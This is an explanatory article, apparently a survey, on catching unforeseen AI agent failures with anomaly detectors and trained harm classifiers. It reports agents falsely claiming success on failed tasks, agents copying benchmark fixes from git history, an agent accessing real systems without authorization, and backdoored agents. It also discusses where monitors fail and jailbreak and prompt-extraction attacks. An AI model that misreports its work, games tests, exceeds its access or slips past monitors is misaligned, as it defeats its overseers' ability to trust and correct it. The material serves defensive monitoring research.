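# Anomaly detection and supervised harm classification for catching unforeseen AI agent failures

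## Unforeseen agent failures and two ways to detect them

Anomaly detection and supervised harm classification are two methods of monitoring AI agents for harmful or wrong behaviour. Developers train a harm classifier on examples labelled safe or harmful, and it outputs a harm score for each new case. They build an anomaly detector from normal or safe data only, and its score measures how far a new case departs from that data. The difference matters most for failures that nobody anticipated when building the monitor, because there are no labelled examples of them to train on.

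*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight, using tools and acting on its environment. Most current agents combine a language model with software that runs it in a loop. The model receives the task and a record of the steps so far, writes its reasoning and issues a tool call, such as a shell command, a database query or a mouse click. The software executes the call and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats until the agent sends a final message.

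A run, or "trajectory", is the full record of one such task: messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. For an agent that operates a desktop computer, *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) logged the screenshot, reasoning text and action at every step, along with how much the screen changed, how long the step took and how much text the model produced. An operator with access to the model itself can also save its activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) saved them at each turn of an agent serving simulated airline and retail customers. The written reasoning needs some caution because it is not always a faithful account of the computation behind the output, as *Recursive Governance* (2026) notes from earlier research.

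The agent's final message is even weaker evidence. Kumar and colleagues gave their agent 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark with automatic grading. The agent failed 71 tasks but claimed success on 64 of them. It never used its command for declaring failure in roughly 9,100 calls. Kumar and colleagues found no sign of strategic deception in this, but an operator relying on the agent's reports would have missed most of the failures.

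Naagarajan and Streif call a failure silent when the agent misses its goal without an error or a crash. Often the agent has stopped early, which they call an omission. Other failures do damage outside the task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a case in which its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents of unauthorized access to real systems during tests.

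### What makes a failure unforeseen

An unforeseen failure is a harmful or wrong behaviour of a kind absent from the examples and rules used to build a particular monitor. A failure can therefore be unforeseen for one monitor even if people have known about it for years and another company's monitor routinely catches it.

A failure can be unforeseen for a monitor even when researchers already know about it. On SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair known software faults, some agents ran git log, a command that lists a project's past changes, and copied the official repair from the history. After other researchers had reported this behaviour, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed an example of it to a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, acting as judge. The model rated the action unsuspicious and described it as "a routine investigation step". When they also gave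 it the report, the same model identified the behaviour as problematic.

Once a builder adds a failure to the examples or the rules, it is therefore no longer unforeseen for the next version of the monitor. Whether a failure counts as unforeseen also depends on how broadly one defines a "kind" of failure. If the labelled examples include an assistant lying about a failed calendar entry, then a lie about a failed payment is arguably the same kind, and a classifier that catches it has not generalised very far. Anyone who tests a monitor on unforeseen failures has to state how broadly they define a kind.

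Monitors built from a language model are also difficult to test on unforeseen failures, because the model's vast pre-training text may well describe the failure in question. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOOD, a benchmark that tests monitors on failures missing from their training. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that models acquire most of their safety behaviour in later training, so leaving a failure out of that stage comes close to the real situation. This is a reasonable approximation, though it means that a failure's absence from such a monitor's training is a matter of degree.

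In Bengio and colleagues' glossary, the similar phrase "out-of-distribution failure" refers to an AI system breaking down on inputs, environments or tasks absent from its own training. That definition covers situations that are new to the agent, but an agent can also fail at a task it has handled thousands of times, in a way its monitor's builders never listed. Such a list will almost certainly have gaps, because agents work in what Bengio and colleagues call open-ended domains, where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every possible use.

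### Two questions to put to a run

A designer can build a monitor to compare an agent's run with known harm or with known normal behaviour. Feng and colleagues phrase these two approaches as the questions "is this safe?" and "is this something I've seen before?"

A harm classifier learns a boundary between safe and harmful training examples, then scores each new case by where it lies relative to that boundary. Training does not ensure that the boundary is in the right place for a kind of harm missing from the examples. Whether the classifier detects such a harm depends on what it has in common with the harms in the training data.

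An anomaly detector addresses the second problem. Its builders collect a reference set of trusted normal data and describe it statistically. In a simple version, they take one measurement, such as the duration of a step, record its mean and spread over normal runs, and score each new step by its distance from the mean in standard deviations. The calculation uses no examples of harm, so the detector doesn't depend on a list of harms that could turn out to be incomplete. However, it measures unfamiliarity, and harm is only one cause of that. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), notes that researchers in anomaly detection tend to regard a departure from the normal as an error, a fraud or an attack, while those in novelty detection welcome it as material for further learning. An agent in daily use produces both kinds of departure, and they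 cannot be distinguished by distance alone.

A prompted judge, like the one in the git log case, is a language model that is given a written policy and a run, and outputs a verdict on whether the run breaks the policy. It fits neither description above, because nobody trains it on labelled cases for this task or gives it a reference set. What it can catch depends on the wording of the policy and on the model's general training. That training can enable it to recognise a harm that the policy does not name, but not reliably, as the git log case shows. Zhong and colleagues class prompted judges and hand-written rules as "supervised" monitoring because both check for known failures, so their use of the word does not imply labelled training data.

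### Four cases

Feng and colleagues give the example of an assistant that keeps a to-do list and adds tasks by calling a function. In the monitor's training data, every function call succeeds and the conversations are labelled "safe". The table extends the example to four cases. A harmless case counts as familiar if the reference set contains cases of the same kind, and a harmful case counts as familiar if the labelled examples contain them.

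| Case | What the assistant does | Harm classifier | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, harmless | Adds "buy groceries" and reports that it did | No alarm | No alarm |
| Familiar, harmful | Sends the user's private notes to an outsider, a leak of a kind among the labelled examples | Alarm | Alarm, if the leak looks unlike normal use |
| New, harmless | Serves its first user who writes in Swahili | No alarm | False alarm |
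| New, harmful | Gets an error from the function and tells the user that the task was added | Likely miss | Alarm |

The anomaly detector might catch the familiar leak because its reference set of normal behaviour contains no leaks. Types of harm that the classifier was trained on still differ from normal behaviour.

These entries describe how each method should behave, given its design. The false alarm in the third row does occur in practice. When Feng and colleagues combined a harm classifier with an anomaly detector, the pair flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations, while the classifier alone flagged none. Adding 20 such conversations to the detector's reference set reduced this to 7.6%. The alarm in the fourth row is much less reliable. The same combination flagged only 2.7% of conversations in which the assistant misreports a missing or failed function, compared with 0.6% for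 the classifier alone.

An anomaly detector compares measurements, so it can miss a new kind of failure if the failed run produces ordinary measurements. Kumar and colleagues found an example in a document-editing task. The agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan contained wrong assumptions about the required style and would have scored 0.29 out of 1. With the right content, the same agent scored 0.99, and no irregularity in behaviour separated the two runs. Training on labelled runs does not necessarily help with such cases either. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) compared a classifier trained on labelled runs with a one-class method, an anomaly detector that encloses the normal data in a boundary. Both missed a small number of failures because these closely resembled normal behaviour.

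### Counting hits and false alarms

Research on these monitors repeatedly uses four measures, three of which can be defined from one set of counts. Kumar and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm while the agent is still working, using a threshold set only on successful runs. The rates they report at one setting correspond to the following counts. A "failure" here is a task not fully solved, whether or not the agent caused harm.

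| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 30 | 41 | 71 |
| Successful runs | 19 | 271 | 290 |
| Total | 49 | 312 | 361 |

Recall is the share of real failures that the monitor flags, here 30 of 71, or 42%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 19 of 290, or 6.6%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, here 30 of 49, or 61%.

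Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from a single row, so they do not change just because failures become rarer. Precision uses both rows, so it falls. With a tenth as many failures and the same successful runs, there would be about 3 correct alarms and still 19 false ones, and precision would be about 14%.

All three numbers change with the threshold, but the fourth measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Kumar and colleagues also compute a score for each whole run, using failure labels to weight the score's components, and this score has an AUROC of 0.828. Pairing each of the 71 failed runs with each of the 290 successful runs gives 20,590 pairs, and the failed run scores higher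 in about 17,000 of them.

A monitor that ranks conversations well overall can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds an operator would use. Feng and colleagues therefore fix the false positive rate at 1%. They choose a threshold t so that P(S(x) > t) = 0.01 over safe conversations, where S(x) is the score of a conversation x, and then report recall as the share of unsafe conversations with S(x) > t. The safe conversations used to set t are all of the familiar kind, so the flagged Swahili conversations do not count towards the 1%. A monitor can meet its target in this evaluation and still produce far more false positives in the first week of a new use.

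Some older work uses "false positive" in the opposite sense from the one above. In the evaluation that Yang and colleagues describe, normal cases are the positive class and anomalies are the negative class, so a "false positive" is an anomaly that the detector missed.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a monitor was built on and the data it receives in use. Research on image recognition distinguishes semantic shift, where a new category appears, from covariate shift, where conditions change. In an example from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), a bicycle is a semantic shift for a vision system that has no concept of bicycles, while familiar objects at night are a covariate shift. The division has to be slightly different for agents, because a new category of behaviour may be harmless and because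 the monitored agent can itself be replaced.

New harms are the shift that a monitor for unforeseen failures exists to catch.

New harmless tasks produce benign novelty, which is behaviour that is new to the monitor but does no damage. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) identifies four sources of change for a tool-using agent: users' requests, the tools, the results the tools return, and moves to a new domain. Each tool result feeds into the agent's next step, so a single change can affect the rest of the run. Benign novelty can trigger alarms. The general monitor in *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) records the normal ranges of generic statistics, such as how often each type of object moves or vanishes, and raises an alarm when a program's operation goes outside those ranges. In tests on changed versions of the video game Seaquest, it raised an alarm in 97% of the 295 cases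 in which the program failed, but also in 73% of the 705 cases in which the program kept at least half of its performance.

Operators cause a distribution shift themselves whenever they upgrade an agent's model. The tasks and possible harms stay the same, but the pace, length and style of the runs change. When Kumar and colleagues applied their unaltered monitor to runs planned by a stronger model, AUROC dropped to 0.717 and the false positive rate tripled. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) reports a steeper fall for detectors of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch an agent to malicious behaviour. Their accuracy was 92.7% on the language model they were trained on and 49.2% on other models, largely because timing patterns differ greatly between models. Adding the model's identity as an input restored accuracy to 90.6%,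 but this requires data from every model in use.

The three shifts are easy to confuse in an experiment. If the harmful runs come from one agent model and the harmless ones from another, an anomaly detector can reach a high AUROC by telling the two models apart. Differences in topic, language or length can raise the AUROC in the same way. A result is evidence about detecting new harms only if the harmless runs match the harmful ones in these respects, or if the experimenters measure the effect of each difference separately.

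## Training a classifier on labelled harms

To build a harm classifier, developers list the harms they want to detect, collect or generate examples, label them, train a model on the labelled examples and choose the score at which it raises an alarm. The list matters most for unforeseen failures, because a harm missing from it will usually be missing from the examples too.

### From a list of harms to an alarm

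The list is usually a taxonomy. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses one for agent runs with three dimensions: where a risk comes from, how the agent goes wrong and what damage results. For example, an instruction hidden in a web page is a source of risk, acting without the user's consent is a failure mode, and financial loss is a harm. With 8 sources, 14 failure modes and 10 harms, the taxonomy has 1,120 combinations. Developers can therefore generate combinations that nobody has observed, but only from the listed categories.

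Developers often generate training examples because they have too few real failures. The laboratory produced more than 100,000 simulated runs. For each run, its software drew one entry from each dimension, selected tools from a library of about 10,000 and set in advance whether the simulated agent would handle the risk safely. Language models then wrote the user's request, the agent's steps and the tools' responses. Quality checks rejected about 48% of the pipeline's output, for example because a tool call was unreadable or the behaviour did not match its intended label.

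The harmless examples need to resemble the harmful ones. If every harmful prompt in the training data was about hacking and every harmless one about cooking, a classifier could separate them by topic alone. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) used a detailed written policy, fixed before any data was generated, to produce harmless prompts that share the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones but differ in intent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) included harmless security questions, such as a request to explain how attackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

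Labelling harms consistently is difficult because people interpret short definitions differently. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, compared definitions of "non-violent crime" on 392 test conversations. Depending on the pair of definitions, the resulting labels differed on 20.9% to 58.7% of conversations. Even with a much longer definition that included rulings on borderline cases, three human labellers were not unanimous on 30.1% of conversations, compared with 8.4% for three language models. The humans often assigned a conversation to a single category when several applied.

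Agent runs are even harder to label. When four language models judged the 500 runs in the test set for *AgentDoG*, they disagreed about 227 of them, and human experts had to review each one.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model's outputs fit the labels. For a case with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for safe) and predicted probability p of harm, the usual loss is −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p). This loss is largest when the model assigns a probability near 1 to the wrong label.

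Finally, developers calibrate the classifier by choosing an alarm threshold using data held out from training. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs to minimise a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. This controls the balance of errors for the kinds of case in the calibration data, but does not guarantee good recall on harms absent from that data.

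### Guard models and constitutional classifiers

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned, or trained further, to evaluate conversations or runs. The laboratory fine-tuned models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to label a whole run "safe" or "unsafe". A run counts as unsafe if any step is unsafe, even when the final message looks fine.

Most guard models were trained on chat data, and many perform poorly on agent runs. On the 500-run test set, Meta's LlamaGuard 4 caught 16.4% of unsafe runs and Google's largest ShieldGemma model caught 2.8%, while the 4-billion-parameter model from *AgentDoG* caught 95.6%. The test runs used tools absent from the *AgentDoG* model's training data, but their harms came from the same taxonomy and the same kind of generator as that data. The 95.6% therefore measures how well the model catches known harms in new settings. On two benchmarks from other groups,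 it caught 98.0% and 77.3% of unsafe runs.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained guard models on synthetic data generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about forbidden and permitted content. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but permit explanations of household chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. Software then translated and paraphrased them or disguised them with known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

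Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier on users' inputs and another on the model's outputs. The output classifier estimates after every token (a word or part of a word) whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer midway. To cover a new harm, developers add a category to the constitution, generate new data and retrain.

The system blocked more than 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques kept out of its training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. An earlier prototype had refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it unusable. However, every jailbreak attempt used one of ten questions about chemical weapons, a subject the constitution covers, so the result is good evidence that such classifiers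 can detect a known harm when the jailbreak technique is new, but not that they can detect harms nobody anticipated.

### Linear probes

A probe is a much smaller classifier that takes the monitored model's own activations as input. If h is the list of activations at one token, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The monitored model computes h anyway, so a probe costs almost nothing to run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

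A probe that scores each token is hard to train on labels that cover whole exchanges, because a harmful exchange may start innocently. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token could not trigger an alarm. They also gave more weight in the loss to the positions with the highest scores, so that training did not push the probe to flag innocent openings. On about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to extract dangerous information, the probe did almost as well as a guard model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two made different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

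The system, a successor to the 2025 classifiers, uses the probe to screen every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the guard model. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation required. The system still targets only the weapons-related harms in its constitution.

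### Prompted judges

A prompted judge avoids retraining because it takes the policy as an input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that read a developer's policy and the content to be judged, then output a verdict with their reasoning. OpenAI contrasts them with conventional classifiers, which never receive the policy and have to infer it from the labels. According to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), OpenAI trained the models to reason from whatever policy a developer provides. They therefore need no labelled examples for a new policy, which is useful when a harm has just come to light.

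OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than these flexible models, and says that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing in some of its launches. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2% on an internal test where an answer counts only if it is right under several policies at once.

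A judge's results also depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gave one language model four prompts for detecting malicious instructions hidden in emails and documents. Recall ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false positive rate rose from 1.4% to 18.9%.

General models can judge agent runs well from a task description alone. GPT-5.2 caught 97.6% of the unsafe runs in *AgentDoG*'s 500-run test set, although it was one of the four models that helped label them. Someone still has to write the policy, and they cannot write a specific rule against a failure they have not thought of.

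### What a harm score estimates

The limits of a trained classifier follow from what its score estimates. Suppose there is only one kind of harm, and let x be the measurements taken from a run. The best possible score is the likelihood ratio

Λ(x) = p(x | harm) / p(x | safe),

which compares how often x occurs among harmful runs with how often it occurs among safe ones. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other score gives higher recall at the same false positive rate. If developers know exactly which harm they are looking for and have plenty of examples, they have no reason to prefer an anomaly detector.

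A classifier trained with the loss above approximates this ratio. By Bayes' rule,

log [P(harm | x) / P(safe | x)] = log Λ(x) + log [P(harm) / P(safe)].

The left side is the log-odds of harm, which the classifier learns to predict. The last term depends only on how common harm is in the training data, so it shifts every score equally and does not affect the ranking.

In practice, "harm" in these formulas means the mixture of harms in the labels. If a share π₁ of the harmful examples belongs to the first kind, π₂ to the second and so on, then

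p(x | harm) = π₁p₁(x) + π₂p₂(x) + …

The labelled harms include no examples of an unforeseen failure. If the failure produces measurements unlike any in the training data, the classifier's scores for them have almost no effect on the loss, so training does not correct them. The classifier still outputs a score, extrapolated from the regions where it had examples. It can be very confident, because the score depends on the ratio between how common x is among harmful runs and how common it is among safe runs, and that ratio does not show whether x is rare in both.

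### A failure that looks safer than normal

An example shows how badly extrapolation can go wrong. Suppose a monitor records the number of tool calls in each run and the number of hosts (computers on a network) that the agent contacts. Normal runs average 20 calls (standard deviation 5) and 3 hosts (standard deviation 1). The correlation between the two is 0.8, since the agent tends to contact more hosts in longer runs. The labelled harms are data leaks, which average 20 calls and 6 hosts, with the same standard deviations and correlation.

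If both groups follow normal distributions, the log of the likelihood ratio is a linear function. Its weights are Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₀ and μ₁ are the averages for normal and harmful runs and Σ is the covariance matrix, with variances 25 and 1 and covariance 0.8 × 5 × 1 = 4. With equal numbers of safe and harmful examples, this gives

log-odds = −(4/3)(calls − 20) + (25/3)(hosts − 4.5).

| Run | Calls | Hosts | Log-odds of harm |
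|---|---|---|---|
| Average normal run | 20 | 3 | −12.5 |
| Average labelled harm | 20 | 6 | +12.5 |
| New failure: agent repeatedly overwrites files | 35 | 3 | −32.5 |
| New failure: agent scans a network | 35 | 12 | +42.5 |

The agent that overwrites files makes far more calls than usual, but the classifier rates it much safer than the average normal run. Its predicted odds of harm are lower by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million.

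The cause is the negative weight on calls. In both groups, each extra call goes with 0.16 extra hosts on average, so a normal run with 35 calls would contact about 5.4 hosts and a data leak about 8.4. This run contacted only 3, which is below both figures but much closer to 5.4, so the classifier strongly favours "normal". That is the correct choice between the two labels, but the run is neither normal nor a data leak.

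A neural network might extrapolate differently from this linear classifier and could flag the run. But nothing in the labels would train it to do so, and its developers could not tell from its accuracy on data leaks whether it would.

### Tests on datasets absent from training

Classifiers can fail even on familiar subjects. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models, using harmless instructions and harmful questions from one dataset at a time. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new questions from the same datasets, but caught between 0% and 43% of harmful questions from two other datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench.

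To find out why, the researchers replaced the harmful content of test questions but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless questions, depending on the model and dataset. After the researchers reworded the questions, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process. They had evidently learned the typical phrasing and vocabulary of harmful questions rather than what makes them harmful.

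A probe trained on a single harmful dataset can easily learn such shortcuts, but probes trained on many datasets also do worse on a dataset they haven't seen. Fomin used about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including jailbreaks, harmful requests and instructions hidden in tool results. He trained a probe on all datasets but one, tested it on the remaining one and repeated this for each dataset in turn. AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 in an ordinary test where training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Across four language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

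Results on individual datasets varied widely around the average. At a fixed threshold, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks in one withheld dataset, InjecAgent, but only 42.8% in HarmBench. With a different underlying language model, it caught 0% of the InjecAgent attacks. One likely reason is that six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could do well in training by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none improved the results by more than 0.7 percentage points.

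A probe can miss a harmful request because the prompt around it is long. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in short prompts, then hid such requests in very long ones. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 13.7% of the requests in short prompts and 99.1% of those in long prompts. In a million-token prompt, a 100-token request makes up only a ten-thousandth of the tokens being averaged.

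A design that takes the highest score over short windows missed only 3.0% of the long attacks, even though it was trained without long examples. But some designs based on a maximum raised too many false alarms, and one flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

Guard models have similar problems. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several on data from seven sources and tested them on two others. On unsafe cases, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) fell from about 90–91% to between 37% and 66%. Accuracy fell much less, from 88–89% to 81–85%, which suggests that most cases from the two other sources were safe and easy to classify. Part of the fall in F1 may therefore come from harmful cases being rarer in those sources, which lowers precision.

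*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* reports a comparison that is harder to explain away.

A 2025 evaluation tested models on 1,300 harmful prompts from public benchmarks and 145 that the researchers wrote. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest score on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. The public prompts may have been in its training data. Granite Guardian's score fell by only 6.5 points, so a drop as large as Qwen3Guard's is not inevitable.

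Tests on new datasets show that classifiers are fragile, but they cannot show how much of the drop in performance comes from new kinds of harm, because a new dataset can also differ from the training data in wording, length and labelling rules. To measure the effect of new harms, researchers have to withhold one kind of harm from training and keep everything else as similar as possible.

### Why some classifiers transfer

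Some of these stricter experiments have gone well. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), researchers removed whole risk topics from a guard model's training data and then tested it on them. Accuracy dropped notably only on copyright violations, to 62.2%. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents a classifier for attacks that try to extract a developer's hidden instructions from a model. The classifier caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from families withheld from training, with no false alarms.

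The network scan in the table above, for example, is a new failure, but like the labelled data leaks it involves an unusually large number of hosts, and the classifier gives that feature a large positive weight. A linear classifier transfers to a new harm if the harm changes the measurements in ways that raise the classifier's score. The prompt-leakage attacks all have the same goal, so they probably have much in common however they are phrased. A request to reproduce a copyrighted text has less in common with a request for help with violence, which may explain the weaker result on copyright.

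Related harms may also share features inside the model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) used examples of one category of harm to choose which parts of a model to remove, then tested the effect on another category. It found that models produce different types of harmful content through a shared mechanism. A probe that picks up this mechanism could detect harmful content on subjects absent from its training data.

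A probe trained to detect harm may instead detect the model's tendency to refuse. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) examines a probe trained on harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. Even after the researchers added harmful requests that the model had answered, refused ones made up at least 95% of the harmful class in 14 of 15 models. Such a probe could transfer well to any subject that the model refuses to discuss, but it would be of little use for an agent that does something harmful without any inclination to refuse.

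There is less evidence on agent runs. *StepShield* (2026) removed all examples of one category of misbehaviour from a prompted judge's instructions. The judge's score for early detection fell by only 0.02 on average, but the model may well have known about these categories from its general training.

Many unforeseen agent failures have little in common with the harms in typical training data. For example, the misreported function calls in Feng and colleagues' tests involve no dangerous words, no forbidden subject and nothing to refuse, which may be why the harm classifier missed almost all of them.

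## Modelling normal behaviour and flagging departures

The builders of an anomaly detector decide what to record about each run, fit a statistical model to a reference set of normal runs, and choose an alarm threshold using other normal runs held back from fitting. New runs that fit the model badly get high scores. A new kind of failure is no harder to detect this way than a known one, provided it changes something the builders record.

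### From recorded runs to an alarm

The choice of measurements limits what a detector can catch. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained classifiers to recognise agent sessions that an attacker had manipulated. AUROC was about 0.64 with only metadata, such as the name of each tool and the length of its response, and 0.89 or more with embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) of each call's arguments and response. Because these classifiers were supervised, the result is evidence about the measurements rather than about anomaly detection. It may also overstate the benefit of embeddings, because the attacked sessions all came from one agent model and the harmless ones from eight, and embeddings probably carry traces of a model's writing style.

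In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) fitted detectors only to healthy agent runs. The basic version records 43 numbers at each step: a 32-number summary of the text, four measures of the model's uncertainty about its own words, and metadata such as the type of action, the delay and any error. A detector without measurements of what the tools returned caught only 27% of 313 failures in which a tool result was corrupt or irrelevant, because the agent behaved much as usual. Adding nine measurements of the results' content raised this to 58%.

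Builders also have to decide how to combine the steps of a run. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, averaged the embeddings of all the steps in an agent's plan and applied standard anomaly detectors to the average. GPT-5 had inserted wrong steps into about 46% of the test plans. One common detector, a one-class support vector machine, had a precision of 45%, no better than picking plans at random. Advani attributes this to averaging, which dilutes one bad step among many good ones. Averaging had the same effect on the probes that missed short harmful requests in very long prompts.

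The reference set has to be trustworthy, which usually means that people or automatic graders have checked the runs. It also has to cover the tasks, tools, languages and settings that the agent will meet in use. The more the builders measure, the more runs they need. For example, a model of how 43 measurements vary together has 946 variances and covariances to estimate.

To set the threshold, builders score normal runs that they did not use for fitting, because a model tends to fit its own training data too well. If they accept false alarms on 1% of normal runs and have 1,000 held-back runs, they choose the value that only ten of the scores exceed. A monitor that scores every step needs one more precaution, since a long run gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. Dubey therefore takes the highest score in each held-back run and sets

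θ = Q₁₋β(maxₜ sₜ),

where sₜ is the score at step t, β is the acceptable share of false alarms and Q₁₋β is the value below which a share 1 − β of the maxima lie.

### Distance from the average run

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a run lies from the average of the reference set, taking into account how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. If x is the list of measurements, μ the average over normal runs and Σ their covariance matrix, the squared distance is

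D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

With a single measurement, D is simply the number of standard deviations from the average.

In the example from the previous section, normal runs average 20 tool calls (standard deviation 5) and 3 hosts (standard deviation 1), with a correlation of 0.8. Writing a for calls − 20 and b for hosts − 3, the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 8ab + 25b²) / 9.

If the two counts follow a Gaussian distribution, 99% of normal runs have a squared distance below 9.2, so this example uses 9.2 as the threshold. With real data, builders would set the threshold from the held-back scores instead.

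| Run | Calls | Hosts | D² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average normal run | 20 | 3 | 0 | No alarm |
| Busy normal run | 30 | 5 | 4.4 | No alarm |
| Average labelled harm (data leak) | 20 | 6 | 25 | Alarm |
| New failure: agent repeatedly overwrites files | 35 | 3 | 25 | Alarm |
| New failure: agent scans a network | 35 | 12 | 130 | Alarm |
| New harmless task | 35 | 3 | 25 | False alarm |
| Harmful run with average counts | 20 | 3 | 0 | Missed |

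The classifier rated the file-overwriting run much safer than an average normal run, but the anomaly detector flags it easily because it accounts for the correlation between calls and hosts. Normal runs with more calls usually contact more hosts too, so 35 calls with only 3 hosts is a very rare combination. About one normal run in 270,000 would score as high. Without the correlation, the score would be the sum of the squared deviations, and both this run and the busy run would pass. The busy run is two standard deviations above average on both counts, which would give 8, and the file-overwriting run is three above on calls and average on hosts, which would give 9.

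The last two rows show the detector's limits. An agent that reformats a folder of files for the first time, at the user's request, might also make 35 calls and contact 3 hosts. Its score would also be 25, so no threshold can separate it from the failure. An agent that pays the wrong supplier in an otherwise ordinary run gets 0, the lowest possible score. Similarly, Dubey observed a real run in which the agent made up a figure and the detector's score stayed flat throughout, because this changed none of the measured behaviour.

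A single average is a poor description of an agent with several kinds of work. Suppose half its normal runs are lookups with about 10 calls and half are research tasks with about 40, each with a standard deviation of 3. The overall average is 25 calls, so a run with 25 calls has a distance of zero, although it is five standard deviations from either kind of normal run. A Gaussian mixture handles this by adding several normal distributions together:

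p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K).

Each component has its own average, covariance matrix and weight, and the anomaly score is −log p(x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common shortcut, which is to take the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest of several group averages.

### Boundaries, predictions and reconstructions

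A one-class support vector machine, which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues proposed in 2001, draws a boundary around the reference set without estimating a density. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two runs are. A typical choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which is 1 for identical runs and close to 0 for very different ones. The kernel corresponds to a mapping φ into a space where a flat surface can separate the reference runs from the origin. Training solves

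minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

where n is the number of reference runs and ξᵢ is the amount by which run i falls outside the boundary. The anomaly score of a new run is

ρ − Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x),

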